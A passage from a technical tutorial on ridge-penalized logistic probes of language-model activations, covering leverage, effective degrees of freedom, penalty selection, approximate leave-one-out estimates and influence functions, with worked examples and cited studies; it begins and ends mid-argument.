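In logistic regression these results hold to first order, once each deviation is divided by √w_i. If labels vary as the fitted probabilities imply, tr H² is the sum over prompts of the variance of p_i divided by w_i. The third total matters less, because a binary label has no separate noise variance to estimate. Cule, Vineis and De Iorio (2011), in *Significance testing in ridge regression for genetic data*, use n − tr(2H − H²) to get standard errors for linear ridge coefficients. For logistic ridge they take the covariance matrix from the last Newton step instead:

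(XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀWX (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹

Multiplying this matrix by XᵀWX and taking the trace gives tr H² again.

In an early study of the logistic case, *Ridge Estimators in Logistic Regression*, le Cessie and van Houwelingen (1992) predicted two-year survival in ovarian cancer from many measurements on relatively few patients. They discussed several ways to choose λ, concentrating on cross-validation with three measures of prediction error: classification error, squared error and minus the log-likelihood. Cule and De Iorio describe the 1992 method as generalized cross-validation. The usual form of that criterion divides the training error by (1 − df(λ)/n)², so computing it requires the sum of the leverages but not the individual values.

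### A worked spectrum

Suppose n = 200 and σ_j² = 1000/j² for j = 1 to 200, so the values fall from 1,000 to 0.025. A few directions then hold most of the variance, which is more realistic for activations than equal variances.

| λ | tr H² | tr H | tr(2H − H²) | Mean leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 160 | 178 | 196 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 64 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 0.02 |

At λ = 0.01, even the weakest direction keeps 71% of its unpenalized contribution, and the leverage scores cluster near 1, as they do when d is slightly below n. At λ = 100, the fit has about as many effective degrees of freedom as an unpenalized regression with four or five predictors.

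At λ = 1, only 31 directions have σ_j² above λ, and they contribute 24 of the 44 effective degrees of freedom. The other 169 contribute less than half a degree of freedom each but 20 in total, so counting only the directions above λ would give 31 instead of 44.

### When the weights change with the fit

The table treats the spectrum as fixed. In a logistic probe, W depends on the fitted probabilities, so a new λ or a new set of labels changes the σ_j as well. Effective degrees of freedom are therefore a property of one fitted probe. An upper limit is available before training, though. No weight exceeds 1/4, so if the singular values of X itself are a_j and there is no intercept,

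df(λ) ≤ Σ_j a_j²/(a_j² + 4λ)

Lowering the penalty raises df, but it also shrinks the weights, so df rises more slowly than it would with fixed weights. For the three orthogonal prompts in the previous section, total df is 1.39 at λ = 1 and 2.79 at λ = 0.000001. If every weight stayed at 1/4, total df would rise from 1.66 to almost exactly 3 over the same range.

The effective degrees of freedom can even fall as the penalty gets weaker, which is impossible with fixed observation weights. This can happen, for example, with a probe that has no intercept and is fitted to two prompts, A with activation (1, 0) and label 1, and B with activation (−3, −10) and label 0.

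| λ | Leverage of A | Leverage of B | df |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

At λ = 0.1, B's leverage comes mainly from its large second coordinate, which is zero for A, so both prompts can have substantial leverage at once. As λ shrinks, B's weight goes to zero faster than λ, as in the two-prompt example in the previous section. In the limit, only A is a support vector, and the total leverage rises back to 1.

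Two different penalties can give the same df, so df alone doesn't identify the fit. Results on weighted linear regression are also of limited use here, because logistic weights come from a fit to the data. Du and Patil show that weighted and unweighted ridge fits become equivalent when their degrees of freedom match, but they assume that the weights are asymptotically independent of the data.

### Why λ should be chosen for prediction

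An existing probe's leverages are those at the λ used to train it. Anyone training a new probe should choose λ for how well the probe predicts, then compute leverage at that value. They should not choose λ to spread out the leverage scores, because the spread has little to do with whether the probe has learned anything, even if it makes the table look more informative.

A bound on the spread makes this clear. The squared leverages are some of the squared entries of H, and all those entries together sum to tr H². The variance of the leverages is therefore at most

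tr H²/n − (tr H/n)²

In the worked spectrum, this limits their standard deviation to 0.09 at λ = 0.01, 0.27 at λ = 1 and 0.10 at λ = 100. Intermediate penalties allow the most spread, and with a fixed spectrum this would also hold if the labels were random.

Choosing λ after seeing the scores also lets an auditor choose the result. In the table above, B ranks first at λ = 0.1 and A ranks first at λ = 0.01. Setting the rule for selecting λ before computing any leverages prevents this.

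No default value is safe for every dataset. Blagus and Goeman (2020), in *Mean squared error of ridge estimators in logistic regression*, studied a simple case in which each observation belongs to one of several groups and each group has its own coefficient. A little shrinkage always reduced the total squared error of the estimated probabilities, but for any fixed λ there were true probabilities for which it shrank too much. With equal group sizes, and estimates approximated by a single Newton step, the best penalty is

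λ = Σ_k π_k(1 − π_k) / Σ_k (1 − 2π_k)²

where π_k is the true probability in group k. This gives λ = 6 if every π_k is 0.6, and λ = 0.14 if every π_k is 0.9. The group coding is far simpler than an activation vector, so these values don't carry over to probes, but the direction probably does: labels that are hard to predict call for a heavier penalty.

### Accuracy, log-loss and information criteria

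Validation accuracy is the simplest criterion and the coarsest. With 72 validation prompts (16% of 450), accuracy changes in steps of 1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is about 4 points when accuracy is 85%. Many values of λ will tie or differ only by noise, so the rule for breaking ties matters.

Accuracy also depends only on the signs of the scores, not their size. The probe for the three orthogonal prompts classifies them all correctly at every λ, although their leverages change greatly with the penalty.

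Validation log-loss is the better criterion when the goal is to measure leverage, because it depends on the fitted probabilities, which also determine the weights in the hat matrix. However, one confident mistake can dominate it. A probability of 0.0001 for the correct label adds as much loss as 87 correct predictions made with probability 0.9. And if the maximum-margin boundary also classifies every validation prompt correctly, the validation loss tends to zero as λ does, so the search may return the smallest value on the grid.

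A chosen λ at either end of the grid suggests that the search should be extended. VSNi's *LRIDGE procedure*, which implements le Cessie and van Houwelingen's method in GenStat, tries values between 0 and 1 by default. Users can turn on cross-validation, which splits the data into ten groups and compares deviance (twice the summed log-loss for binary labels) or, optionally, squared error or the number of wrong predictions. With a few hundred prompts, cross-validation is preferable to a single split because it uses every prompt for validation once. Approximate leave-one-out error estimates the result of holding out each prompt individually, without refitting the probe.

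Related prompts should go into the same split. Gao and colleagues compared their tuned logistic probe with xRFM, a nonlinear probe, on true and false statements from CounterFact. When statements were assigned to splits individually, the logistic probe was 1.94 points more accurate at the best layer. When all statements about the same subject went into the same split, the difference was 0.01 points. A validation set that shares subjects with the training set could likewise lead to a poor choice of λ.

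Information criteria need no validation data. They add a charge for complexity to the training loss, with effective degrees of freedom in place of a parameter count:

AIC(λ) = 2 × summed loss + 2 df(λ)

BIC(λ) = 2 × summed loss + log(n) df(λ)

*Classification of microarray data with penalized logistic regression* (2001) used AIC to choose a ridge penalty for gene-expression data and found that the method performed well on a public leukaemia dataset. *Pilot-Projected Nonlinear Self-Interference Estimation with Simultaneous Uplink Training* (2026), a paper on radio signals, chose its ridge penalty with the linear-regression form of BIC.

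AIC and BIC both rest on approximations for models with few parameters relative to n, which rarely describes a probe. When the data are separable, they can also disagree sharply about a nearly unpenalized fit. For example, with 450 prompts, of which 100 are support vectors, the loss vanishes and df tends to 100 as λ goes to zero, so AIC tends to 200 and BIC to 611. A useless probe that gives every prompt a probability of 0.5 scores 624 on both. The nearly unpenalized probe therefore beats the useless one by about 424 points on AIC but only 13 on BIC, and neither score is based on new prompts. Held-out log-loss is the safer choice whenever there are enough labels for it.

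### Tuned and fixed penalties on real activations

Gao and colleagues tested how much tuning helps. They wanted directions that could be added to a model's activations to change its output, so they measured stability as well as accuracy. The models were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 7B, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used the same six datasets as the separability test described earlier. For every layer of every model, they trained probes on the last token's activations, using five random splits into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data.

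The search for the tuned probe's penalty covered 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 down to 0.01 in the units used here. It started at the largest λ and moved to a smaller one only if validation accuracy improved, so it kept the larger λ when accuracies tied. The fixed probe used λ = 1. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over the six models. The best layer is the one with the highest validation accuracy.

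| Dataset | Fixed, best layer | Tuned, best layer | Fixed, all layers | Tuned, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common claims | 67.1 | 73.4 | 64.7 | 70.6 |
| Hate speech | 70.2 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 73.7 |
| CounterFact | 80.0 | 84.3 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 91.7 | 92.6 | 86.6 | 88.5 |
| Sentiment | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 99.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| Average | 83.6 | 86.6 | 78.3 | 81.9 |

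Tuning raised average accuracy by 3.08 points at the best layer and 3.52 points across all layers. Most of the gain came from the three datasets hardest for the fixed probe. On facts about cities, where the fixed probe was already almost perfect at its best layer, tuning made no real difference. This fits the pattern in Blagus and Goeman's formula, in which noisier labels need more shrinkage. It also suggests that scikit-learn's default of λ = 1 is often too weak for standardized activations and difficult labels.

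Tuning also made the probes' directions more stable, raising the median similarity between refits on random 80% subsets from 0.81 to 0.90. The tuned probe was more stable in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The three exceptions were facts about cities in both Qwen models tested and sentiment in the larger one.

These results provide little evidence about leverage, because Gao and colleagues didn't compute leverages or remove prompts one at a time. Each stability score averages 190 pairs of refits, and in about two thirds of pairs any given prompt is used in both refits or in neither. A single very influential prompt could therefore have only a modest effect on the average.

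A more stable probe direction doesn't necessarily mean that leverage ranks prompts better. If the intercept is unpenalized, every fitted probability approaches the overall share of positive labels as λ grows. The condition λβ = Σ_i (y_i − p_i)x_i then makes β proportional to the difference between the two class means. That direction is very stable because it averages over all the prompts. In the same limit, every leverage tends to 1/n. Gao and colleagues included a probe based on the difference of class means in the raw activations. Its median stability was 0.99, the highest of the five methods, but its accuracy across all layers was 7.15 points below the tuned probe's.

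### Keeping k principal components instead

Another way to get usable leverages is to train an unpenalized probe on only the first k principal components of the activations, which are the k perpendicular directions with the most variance. As long as the labels overlap in these k coordinates, Pregibon's original formula applies with d = k. The leverages then sum to k and average k/n. With 20 components and 450 prompts, the mean is about 0.04, and the usual cut-off of twice the mean makes sense again.

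Ridge shrinks each direction partially, whereas component selection keeps or drops it entirely. In the worked spectrum, ridge with λ = 1 and a probe on the first 44 components both have a tr H of about 44. Ridge keeps 91% of direction 10, 34% of direction 44, 33% of direction 45 and 9% of direction 100. Its tr H² is 24, compared with 44 for the component probe, so the two fits have about the same total leverage but different variances.

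Principal components are computed without the labels, so keeping only the first k can discard the direction that separates the classes. Suppose 200 activations have two coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and the same mean in both classes. The second is 1 for every prompt labelled 1 and −1 for every prompt labelled 0. The first component is the first coordinate, so a probe with k = 1 discards all of the label signal. A ridge probe with λ = 1 and no intercept gives the first coordinate zero weight and assigns a probability of 0.98 to every prompt's correct label. Ridge can also suppress a weak direction that carries the label if its σ_j² is far below λ, but it doesn't remove the direction.

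Cule and De Iorio compared ridge and principal component regression for linear models in four simulated settings, matching them on tr H². Ridge usually had less bias in three of the four. Component regression did better in the setting where the predictors were moderately correlated and all coefficients were equal. Every setting had more observations than predictors, so the comparison is only indirectly relevant to probes.

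*Ridge Regression in Prediction Problems* (Cule and De Iorio, 2013) uses principal components to choose the ridge penalty. For binary outcomes, the method fits a logistic regression on the first r components and sets the penalty to r divided by the squared length of the coefficient vector. It picks the r closest to the degrees of freedom of the resulting ridge fit. On simulated genetic data, the classification error was 0.46, compared with 0.47 when cross-validation chose r. Both errors are close to chance, and they differ by less than the standard deviation of 0.03, so the test doesn't favour either method.

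The method has a further problem when a probe's labels are separable on the first r components, because the coefficients then have no finite estimate and the formula gives a penalty of zero. According to R Documentation's *Logistic ridge regression*, the ridge package uses this method by default, so anyone using it for a probe should set λ explicitly.

Separation also limits how many components can be kept without a penalty. By Cover's count, 450 prompts with random labels are usually separable once k exceeds 225, and a strong signal lowers that threshold. A small ridge penalty on the retained coordinates keeps the fit finite, though the leverages then sum to less than k. Comparing this probe's held-out log-loss with that of a ridge probe on all d coordinates shows whether the discarded components mattered.

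### What to report with a leverage table

A leverage of 0.3 is high if the mean is 0.02 and low if the mean is 0.89, so readers need to know the fit's mean leverage to interpret it.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| n in the fit that produced the scores, and d | Together they show whether unpenalized leverage would equal 1 for every prompt |
| λ and the objective it belongs to | A missed factor of n can push every score close to 1 |
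| How λ was chosen, and the range searched | Shows whether the choice came before the scores |
| Layer, token position, centring and scaling | Ridge-adjusted leverage depends on the scale of each coordinate |
| Treatment of the intercept | An unpenalized one adds 1 to the total |
| Effective degrees of freedom, and which version | tr H divided by n is the mean leverage |

Package conventions make the second and fourth items easy to get wrong. Cule and colleagues write the logistic Hessian as XᵀWX + 2λI, so their λ must be doubled to match the scale used here. By default, the ridge package scales each predictor so that its squared values sum to 1, whereas standardizing to unit variance makes them sum to roughly n. With 450 prompts, the same numerical penalty is therefore about 450 times as strong under the package's default. R Documentation lists two totals in the fitted object, degrees of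 freedom for the model and for variance. Only the first gives the mean leverage.

For the worked spectrum at λ = 1, this caption might be enough: "The probe uses last-token activations from layer 20, standardized on the training set, with n = 200 prompts and d = 4,096 dimensions. It has no intercept. The penalty (λ/2)‖β‖² is added to the summed loss, and λ = 1 was chosen from the range 0.01 to 10,000 by ten-fold cross-validated log-loss. The effective degrees of freedom are tr H = 44, and the mean leverage is 0.22."

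## How to estimate what removing one prompt would do

Leverage measures how strongly a prompt's label could affect the probe. An auditor can measure a prompt's actual effect by deleting it and retraining, but doing this for all n prompts takes n refits. Approximate leave-one-out (ALO) estimates the results of all n refits from the original fit, using its fitted probabilities and ridge-adjusted leverages.

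### One Newton step from the full fit

Let ℓ_i be the logistic loss of prompt i as a function of its score x_iᵀβ. Its first derivative is ℓ'_i = p_i − y_i and its second is ℓ''_i = w_i. Let J = XᵀWX + λI be the Hessian of the penalized loss at the fitted coefficients β̂.

As in Pregibon's deletion diagnostics, one takes a single Newton step from β̂ towards the minimum without prompt i, but the Hessian now includes the penalty:

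β̃_(−i) = β̂ + (J − w_i x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ x_i ℓ'_i = β̂ + J⁻¹x_i ℓ'_i/(1 − h_i(λ))

The second form follows from the Sherman–Morrison identity and needs only one inverse for all the prompts. Multiplying by x_iᵀ, and using w_i x_iᵀJ⁻¹x_i = h_i(λ), gives the estimated score of prompt i from a probe trained without it:

x_iᵀβ̃_(−i) = x_iᵀβ̂ + (ℓ'_i/ℓ''_i) · h_i(λ)/(1 − h_i(λ))

Rahnama Rad and Maleki derive this formula for a wide class of losses and penalties. It also holds with an unpenalized intercept, as long as h_i(λ) includes the intercept's contribution.

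The formula is easier to read in terms of the margin m_i, the score with its sign reversed if the label is 0. Let q_i be the fitted probability of the correct label. Then ℓ'_i/ℓ''_i has absolute value (1 − q_i)/(q_i(1 − q_i)) = 1/q_i, and the estimated held-out margin is

m_i − (1/q_i) · h_i/(1 − h_i)

When the probe classifies a prompt correctly, 1/q_i lies between 1 and 2, so the correction varies mostly with the leverage. The factor h_i/(1 − h_i) is 0.25 at a leverage of 0.2, 1 at 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

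It grows so fast because 1 − h_i is the share of the objective's curvature along this prompt's score that comes from the other prompts and the penalty. At a leverage of 0.9, deleting the prompt leaves only a tenth of that curvature, so the same pull moves the score ten times as far. Rearranging the formula shows that the held-out prediction has the wrong sign exactly when h_i exceeds q_i m_i/(1 + q_i m_i). For a margin of 3, that threshold is 0.74.

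The same step estimates the effect on any other prompt. If its activation is x, its score changes by

xᵀJ⁻¹x_i · ℓ'_i/(1 − h_i(λ))

For an audit, the change in the probe's outputs on a separate test set is usually more important than the removed prompt's own held-out score, because it shows whether the probe would behave differently in use. The held-out score shows how well the rest of the data predicts that prompt's label.

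### The three orthogonal prompts

The earlier example has three prompts with mutually orthogonal activations, no intercept and λ = 1. The probe fits all three labels. Each prompt's leverage is h_i = q_i m_i/(1 + q_i m_i), so h_i/(1 − h_i) = q_i m_i. The estimated held-out margin is therefore m_i − m_i = 0.

The exact answer is also zero. A probe trained on the other two prompts has a β that is a weighted sum of their activations, and both are perpendicular to the deleted prompt's activations, so the probe gives the deleted prompt a probability of 0.5. The training fit looks perfect, although none of the three labels can be predicted from the other two prompts.

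| Squared norm | Margin in full fit | Leverage | Held-out margin, influence function | Held-out margin, ALO | Held-out margin, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.76 | 2.57 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting a prompt here doesn't change the probe's predictions for the other two, because their activations are perpendicular to the change in β. It would change the prediction for a test prompt whose activation has a nonzero dot product with the deleted prompt's activation.

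Leave-one-out accuracy can mislead when held-out margins are very close to zero, because it counts only their signs. Suppose 100 prompts have balanced labels, and the penalty is so heavy that only the unpenalized intercept matters. Removing a prompt labelled 1 leaves 49 positive labels out of 99, so its held-out logit is log(49/50) = −0.02. By symmetry, every held-out logit is slightly on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy is 0%. ALO also gives −0.02, so the approximation doesn't cause this result. Log-loss is more informative here because it reflects how small the errors are, and it is barely above that of a coin flip.

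### What the influence function leaves out

The influence-function column gives an older and more widely used estimate. It takes the effect of a tiny reduction in the prompt's weight in the loss and extrapolates linearly to a weight of zero. The estimated change in the coefficients is J⁻¹x_i ℓ'_i, which is the Newton step without the division by 1 − h_i(λ).

The influence function omits the factor 1/(1 − h_i) because it still includes prompt i's own contribution to the curvature after the prompt is removed. Its estimate is therefore only 1 − h_i times the one-step change. For the prompt with squared norm 100, that is 24% of the change, and the estimated held-out probability of the correct label is 0.93 instead of 0.5. In the worked spectrum from the previous section, the mean leverage at λ = 0.01 was 0.89, so a typical estimate would be about a ninth of the one-step change. Because the factor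 differs between prompts, omitting it can also change their ranking.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested how much dividing by 1 − h_i matters for logistic regressions trained on frozen embeddings, which are much like probes. One of their five main datasets, DogFish, has more dimensions (2,048) than images (1,800). They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, either at random or in clusters, and refitted the classifier. They then compared the actual changes in test probabilities, test loss and training loss with the changes predicted by summing the plain influence functions, and by summing them after dividing each by 1 − h_i.

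The plain version usually underestimated the changes, while the rescaled version stayed close to the refits on all five datasets. In a further test on film reviews with 512-dimensional embeddings, the two versions agreed when n was much larger than d, and the plain one became less accurate as n fell. On DogFish, the plain version was accurate only with a strong penalty, as the formula implies, because a strong penalty makes every leverage small.

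Rubinstein and Hopkins also ran an experiment that resembles an audit for labelling errors. They added a mislabelled photograph, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the classifier's output for that photograph. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the actual changes than the plain ones, which tended to understate them. An auditor using the plain estimates could therefore miss a mislabelled example because its leverage is high.

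*Newfluence* (2025) simulated ridge logistic regression with n = 500 examples and d = 1,000 dimensions, and compared estimated with actual influence on the loss at 100 new points. The Newton-based estimate was again much more accurate than the influence function.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) also gives a theoretical explanation of why the Newton step is more accurate than the influence function when the data have few dimensions. It analyses logistic regression with independent Gaussian features. For one randomly chosen example, the Newton step's error is of order d/n², and the gap between the Newton step and the influence function is of order d^(3/2)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The Newton step is therefore more accurate by a factor of about √d. The proof requires d to be much smaller than √n, which is about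 21 for 450 prompts, and every probe discussed here has far more dimensions than that. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the scaling is similar for random deletions at larger d.

### How accurate one step is when d exceeds n

Rahnama Rad and Maleki prove a bound that allows d to be comparable to n or larger. With high probability, the largest error in any prompt's held-out score is at most C/√d, where C grows no faster than a power of log n as n and d increase in proportion. An auditor would want this kind of bound because it covers the worst prompt and not only the average.

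The theorem assumes the activation vectors are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and a common covariance. It also assumes the curvature of the leave-one-out objective stays above some constant ν on the line between the full fit and the exact refit. Rubinstein and Hopkins object that earlier analyses give no reason to expect enough curvature there. A ridge penalty partly answers this objection by guaranteeing curvature of at least λ. But when d is at least n, some directions get no curvature from the remaining n − 1 prompts, so ν can't be larger than λ.

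The constant C contains terms in 1/ν³ and 1/ν⁵, so halving λ makes the bound between 8 and 32 times as large. Even with favourable values, the bound is too loose to use as an error bar. With 450 prompts, 4,096 dimensions, and ν and the theorem's other constants all set to 1, it allows an error of up to about 256 logits.

A probe's λ may be further from favourable values than it appears. The theorem uses activations whose squared length stays roughly constant as d grows, whereas standardized activations have a squared length of about d. Dividing them by √d to match the theorem turns λ into λ/d. A probe with 4,096 standardized coordinates and λ = 1 therefore has a penalty of 0.00024 on the theorem's scale.

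The experiments are more encouraging than the bound, but few of them resemble a probe.

| Test by Rahnama Rad and Maleki | Model | n | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar echoes from a metal cylinder or a rock | Logistic; ridge, LASSO and elastic net | 208 | 60 |
| Simulated binary labels | Logistic; LASSO | n/d = 5, 1 and 1/10 | varies |
| Activity of a neuron in a moving rat | Poisson; LASSO | 3,133 | 10,000 |

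LASSO penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, and elastic net combines this penalty with the ridge penalty. In all three tests, ALO tracked exact leave-one-out error well over a wide range of λ. Of the three, only the sonar test used ridge logistic regression, and its data have more examples than dimensions. On the neuron data, ALO took 7 seconds and exact leave-one-out took 60,428 seconds, or almost 17 hours. Most entries of the neuron data matrix are zero, which violates the Gaussian assumption.

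Rahnama Rad and Maleki found that their leave-one-out approximation becomes less accurate at extremely small λ, especially when d exceeds n. They don't consider this serious, because the λ that gives the lowest prediction error tends to be much larger. That reassures people choosing λ, but anyone auditing an existing probe has to use the λ it was trained with, which may be very small.

### Why a small penalty makes one step fail

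The earlier two-prompt example shows what goes wrong. Prompt A has activation (1, 0) and label 1, prompt B has activation (−3, −1) and label 0, and the probe has no intercept. The table gives A's margin before and after deleting A.

| λ | Full fit | Held-out, exact | Held-out, ALO | Held-out, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
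| 0.01 | 3.36 | 1.57 | 0.13 | 2.58 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 2.17 | 0.01 | 4.40 |

At λ = 1, ALO and the influence function both give good estimates. At λ = 0.001, a probe trained on B alone assigns a probability of 0.90 to A's correct label, but ALO's estimate implies that B's label provides no information about A's. The influence function errs by about as much in the other direction.

In the full fit at λ = 0.001, B has a margin of 15.7, where its loss is almost flat. The Newton step uses the curvature at that point, so B's loss does little to limit how far β shrinks towards zero. In an actual refit, B's margin would fall as β shrank, and the resulting rise in its loss would stop β from shrinking further. Newton's method recomputes the curvature at every step and needs about eight more steps to get close to 2.17.

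This is a risk whenever a lightly penalized probe classifies its training prompts with great confidence. Prompts with almost no leverage in the full fit can become support vectors once another prompt is removed, and a single step doesn't account for this change. The ALO estimate may then greatly overstate how much the probe depends on the removed prompt.

### When one correction fits every prompt

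The ALO correction can be written as ℓ'_i v_i, where

v_i = h_i/(w_i(1 − h_i)) = x_iᵀ(J − w_i x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹x_i

*Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference I* (Bellec, 2025) shows that for Gaussian activations with covariance Σ, every v_i is close to the same number, tr(ΣJ⁻¹). This is because the matrix inside v_i comes almost entirely from the other prompts, and a long Gaussian vector that is independent of the matrix nearly always gives about the same value of the quadratic form, much as the average of many dice rolls is nearly always about 3.5.

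The result covers logistic regression with a ridge penalty. Apart from rare datasets with unusually long activation vectors, the sum of the squared differences between v_i and the trace over all n prompts has a bounded expectation. The typical difference is therefore of order 1/√n, and so is the gap between ALO and exact leave-one-out error. A bounded sum still allows a large error for one prompt, so the result helps more with estimating average error than with auditing individual prompts. The penalty must grow in proportion to n for the bound to keep the same constant.

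Bellec's analysis implies that leverage can depend on a prompt only through its weight. If v_i equals a common value τ, then h_i = w_iτ/(1 + w_iτ), so ranking prompts by leverage is the same as ranking them by how close their fitted probabilities are to 0.5. Leverage adds information about the activations only as far as they differ from a single Gaussian cloud, for instance because some are much longer than others or belong to small clusters. The three orthogonal prompts are an extreme case, with v_i equal to 1, 4 and 100.

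One can check this on a real probe without knowing Σ. Bellec gives an approximation to the trace that uses only known quantities:

τ ≈ Σ_i h_i / Σ_i w_i(1 − h_i)

The numerator is the effective degrees of freedom. If the v_i are all close to this ratio, the leverage table adds little information to the fitted probabilities.

The newest result, in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to penalties that set coefficients to zero. Deleting an example can change which coefficients are zero, and this adds an error that affects sparse probes but not ridge probes. On average the added error is at most of order log^(3/2)(en)/√n, where e is the base of natural logarithms. A previous analysis had given n^(−1/24) up to logarithmic factors. With 450 prompts the new rate is still 0.89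 before multiplying by its constant, so it describes how the error shrinks in large datasets but gives little indication of its size in a small one. Lin and colleagues also note that exact leave-one-out generally misestimates the error on new data by about 1/√n, so a more precise approximation to it would add little.

### Least squares, where the formula is exact

The one-step estimate is inexact because the curvature of the logistic loss changes as the fit moves. Squared error has constant curvature, so one Newton step reaches the exact answer. A researcher can use this by coding the labels as +1 and −1 and fitting an ordinary ridge regression to them. With G = XXᵀ and no intercept, the exact held-out prediction for prompt i is

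y_i − [(G + λI)⁻¹y]_i / [(G + λI)⁻¹]_ii

When G is invertible, this converges, as λ goes to zero, to the deletion formula given earlier for leverages of 1.

For prompts A and B at λ = 0, the formula gives held-out predictions of 0.3 and −3, and refitting by hand confirms both. Both signs are correct, so each prompt's label matches the one predicted from the other prompt. ALO does not show this agreement for A in the lightly penalized logistic probe. For the three orthogonal prompts, the formula again gives zero.

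The least-squares hat matrix doesn't depend on the labels, so the same inverse can be reused for any number of alternative labellings, such as shuffled labels or a second annotator's labels.

Its main drawback is that it describes a different probe. Squared error penalizes a score of −3 for missing the target of −1, even though the classification is correct and confident. Raw least-squares scores also make poor probabilities. *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* corrects the probabilities by multiplying all the coefficients by one number, chosen together with λ to minimize the log-loss of the held-out predictions. The paper compares this method with ridge logistic regression on 273 datasets, and the table shows how often each had the lower error.

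| Data | Datasets | Fewer mistakes: least squares / logistic | Lower log-loss: least squares / logistic | Median speed-up in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, with interactions | 95 | 35 / 59 | 45 / 50 | 30 times |
| Gene expression | 72 | 12 / 29 | 48 / 24 | 140 times |
| Time series | 106 | 70 / 34 | 78 / 28 | 140 times |

The gene-expression datasets are closest in shape to a probe's training data, with 12 to 357 examples and more than 12,000 features. Logistic regression made fewer mistakes than least squares more often than it made more, but the two tied on 31 of the 72 datasets and most differences were small. Least squares had the lower log-loss on two thirds of the datasets.

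Least squares is a serious option for a new probe, and its deletion results are exact as long as λ and the scaling factor stay fixed. If the probe is already logistic, least squares only provides a second estimate. When the two methods disagree about a prompt, retraining the logistic probe without that prompt shows the actual effect of removing it.

### Checking the estimates by refitting

Exact refits take less computation when there are more dimensions than prompts, because the fitted β is a weighted sum of the training activations. A refit needs only the inner products of those activations, and deleting prompt i means deleting row i and column i of XXᵀ. With 450 prompts, each Newton step takes about 0.09 billion operations. Refitting the probe 450 times with ten steps each takes about 0.4 trillion, which a laptop can do in about a minute, so there is little reason to approximate for a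 single layer. The total work grows as n⁴, however, so 5,000 prompts would need about 15,000 times as much. ALO is most useful for datasets of that size, or for comparing many layers, models or penalties.

When refitting everything is too expensive, the following procedure combines the two:

1. Compute the ALO margin of every prompt, and the estimated effect of each deletion on a fixed set of test prompts.
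2. Refit exactly without each of the 20 or so prompts with the largest estimated effects.
3. Do the same for about 30 prompts drawn at random from the rest.
4. Plot the exact changes against the estimated ones. If they disagree, take more Newton steps or refit without every prompt.

The random sample is for finding influential prompts that ALO has missed, because checking only the largest estimates can't reveal them. Even if none of 30 random prompts shows a serious error, up to about 10% of the others could have one, at 95% confidence.

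A fair comparison changes only the training set. λ must stay the same on the summed-loss scale, so if the software averages the loss, its penalty setting needs multiplying by n/(n − 1) after one deletion. The means and standard deviations used to standardize the activations should also stay fixed. The optimizer needs a strict stopping rule, since a loose one can leave errors larger than the effect of one prompt. Finding out what would have happened if the researchers had never collected a prompt requires rerunning the whole pipeline, including standardization and the choice of λ, and the answer may differ.

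### Deleting related prompts together

Deleting one prompt at a time understates the influence of similar prompts, because those that remain still support the same fit. Suppose the orthogonal prompt with squared norm 4 occurs twice with the same label, and λ = 1. Each copy has a margin of 1.48 and a leverage of 0.27, compared with a leverage of 0.44 if the prompt occurs only once. Deleting one copy lowers the margin only to 1.04, but deleting both lowers it to zero.

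Adding up the effects of single deletions doesn't solve the problem. A group T of prompts needs a joint Newton step, which gives the scores

η̃_T = η̂_T − W_T^(−1/2) H_TT (I − H_TT)⁻¹ r_T

Here η̂_T contains the group's scores in the full fit, r_T contains its Pearson residuals, and H_TT is the block of H(λ) with the group's rows and columns. When the group is a single prompt, the formula reduces to the ALO formula. The off-diagonal entries of H_TT measure how much the prompts in the group affect one another's fitted values.

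| Method | Estimated margin after deleting both copies |
|---|---|
| Sum of two influence functions | 0.81 |
| Sum of two ALO corrections | 0.56 |
| Joint Newton step | 0 |
| Exact refit | 0 |

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) also shows that the influence function underestimates the joint Newton step when the deleted points are copies of one point. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum of the rescaled estimates stays close to the joint step if the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix are small. Their bound on the difference grows with the square of the group's size and applies only up to a maximum size, which shrinks as those entries grow. That maximum is 1.3 for the two copies, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

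Probe datasets often contain such groups because researchers write many prompts from one template or about one subject, as in CounterFact. An auditor should define the groups by how the prompts were written, before looking at any estimates, and delete each group as a whole. The groups are usually few enough that the auditor can refit the probe exactly after each deletion.

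## How to read and check a ranking of prompts by leverage

An auditor who can run only a few exact refits can use a leverage ranking to choose which prompts to leave out first. When d is large, though, a prompt's rank may depend almost entirely on the length of its activation vector and how uncertain the probe is about its label.

### Norm and uncertainty

Let J_(−i) be the penalized Hessian J without prompt i's own term. Rearranging the earlier definition of v_i gives

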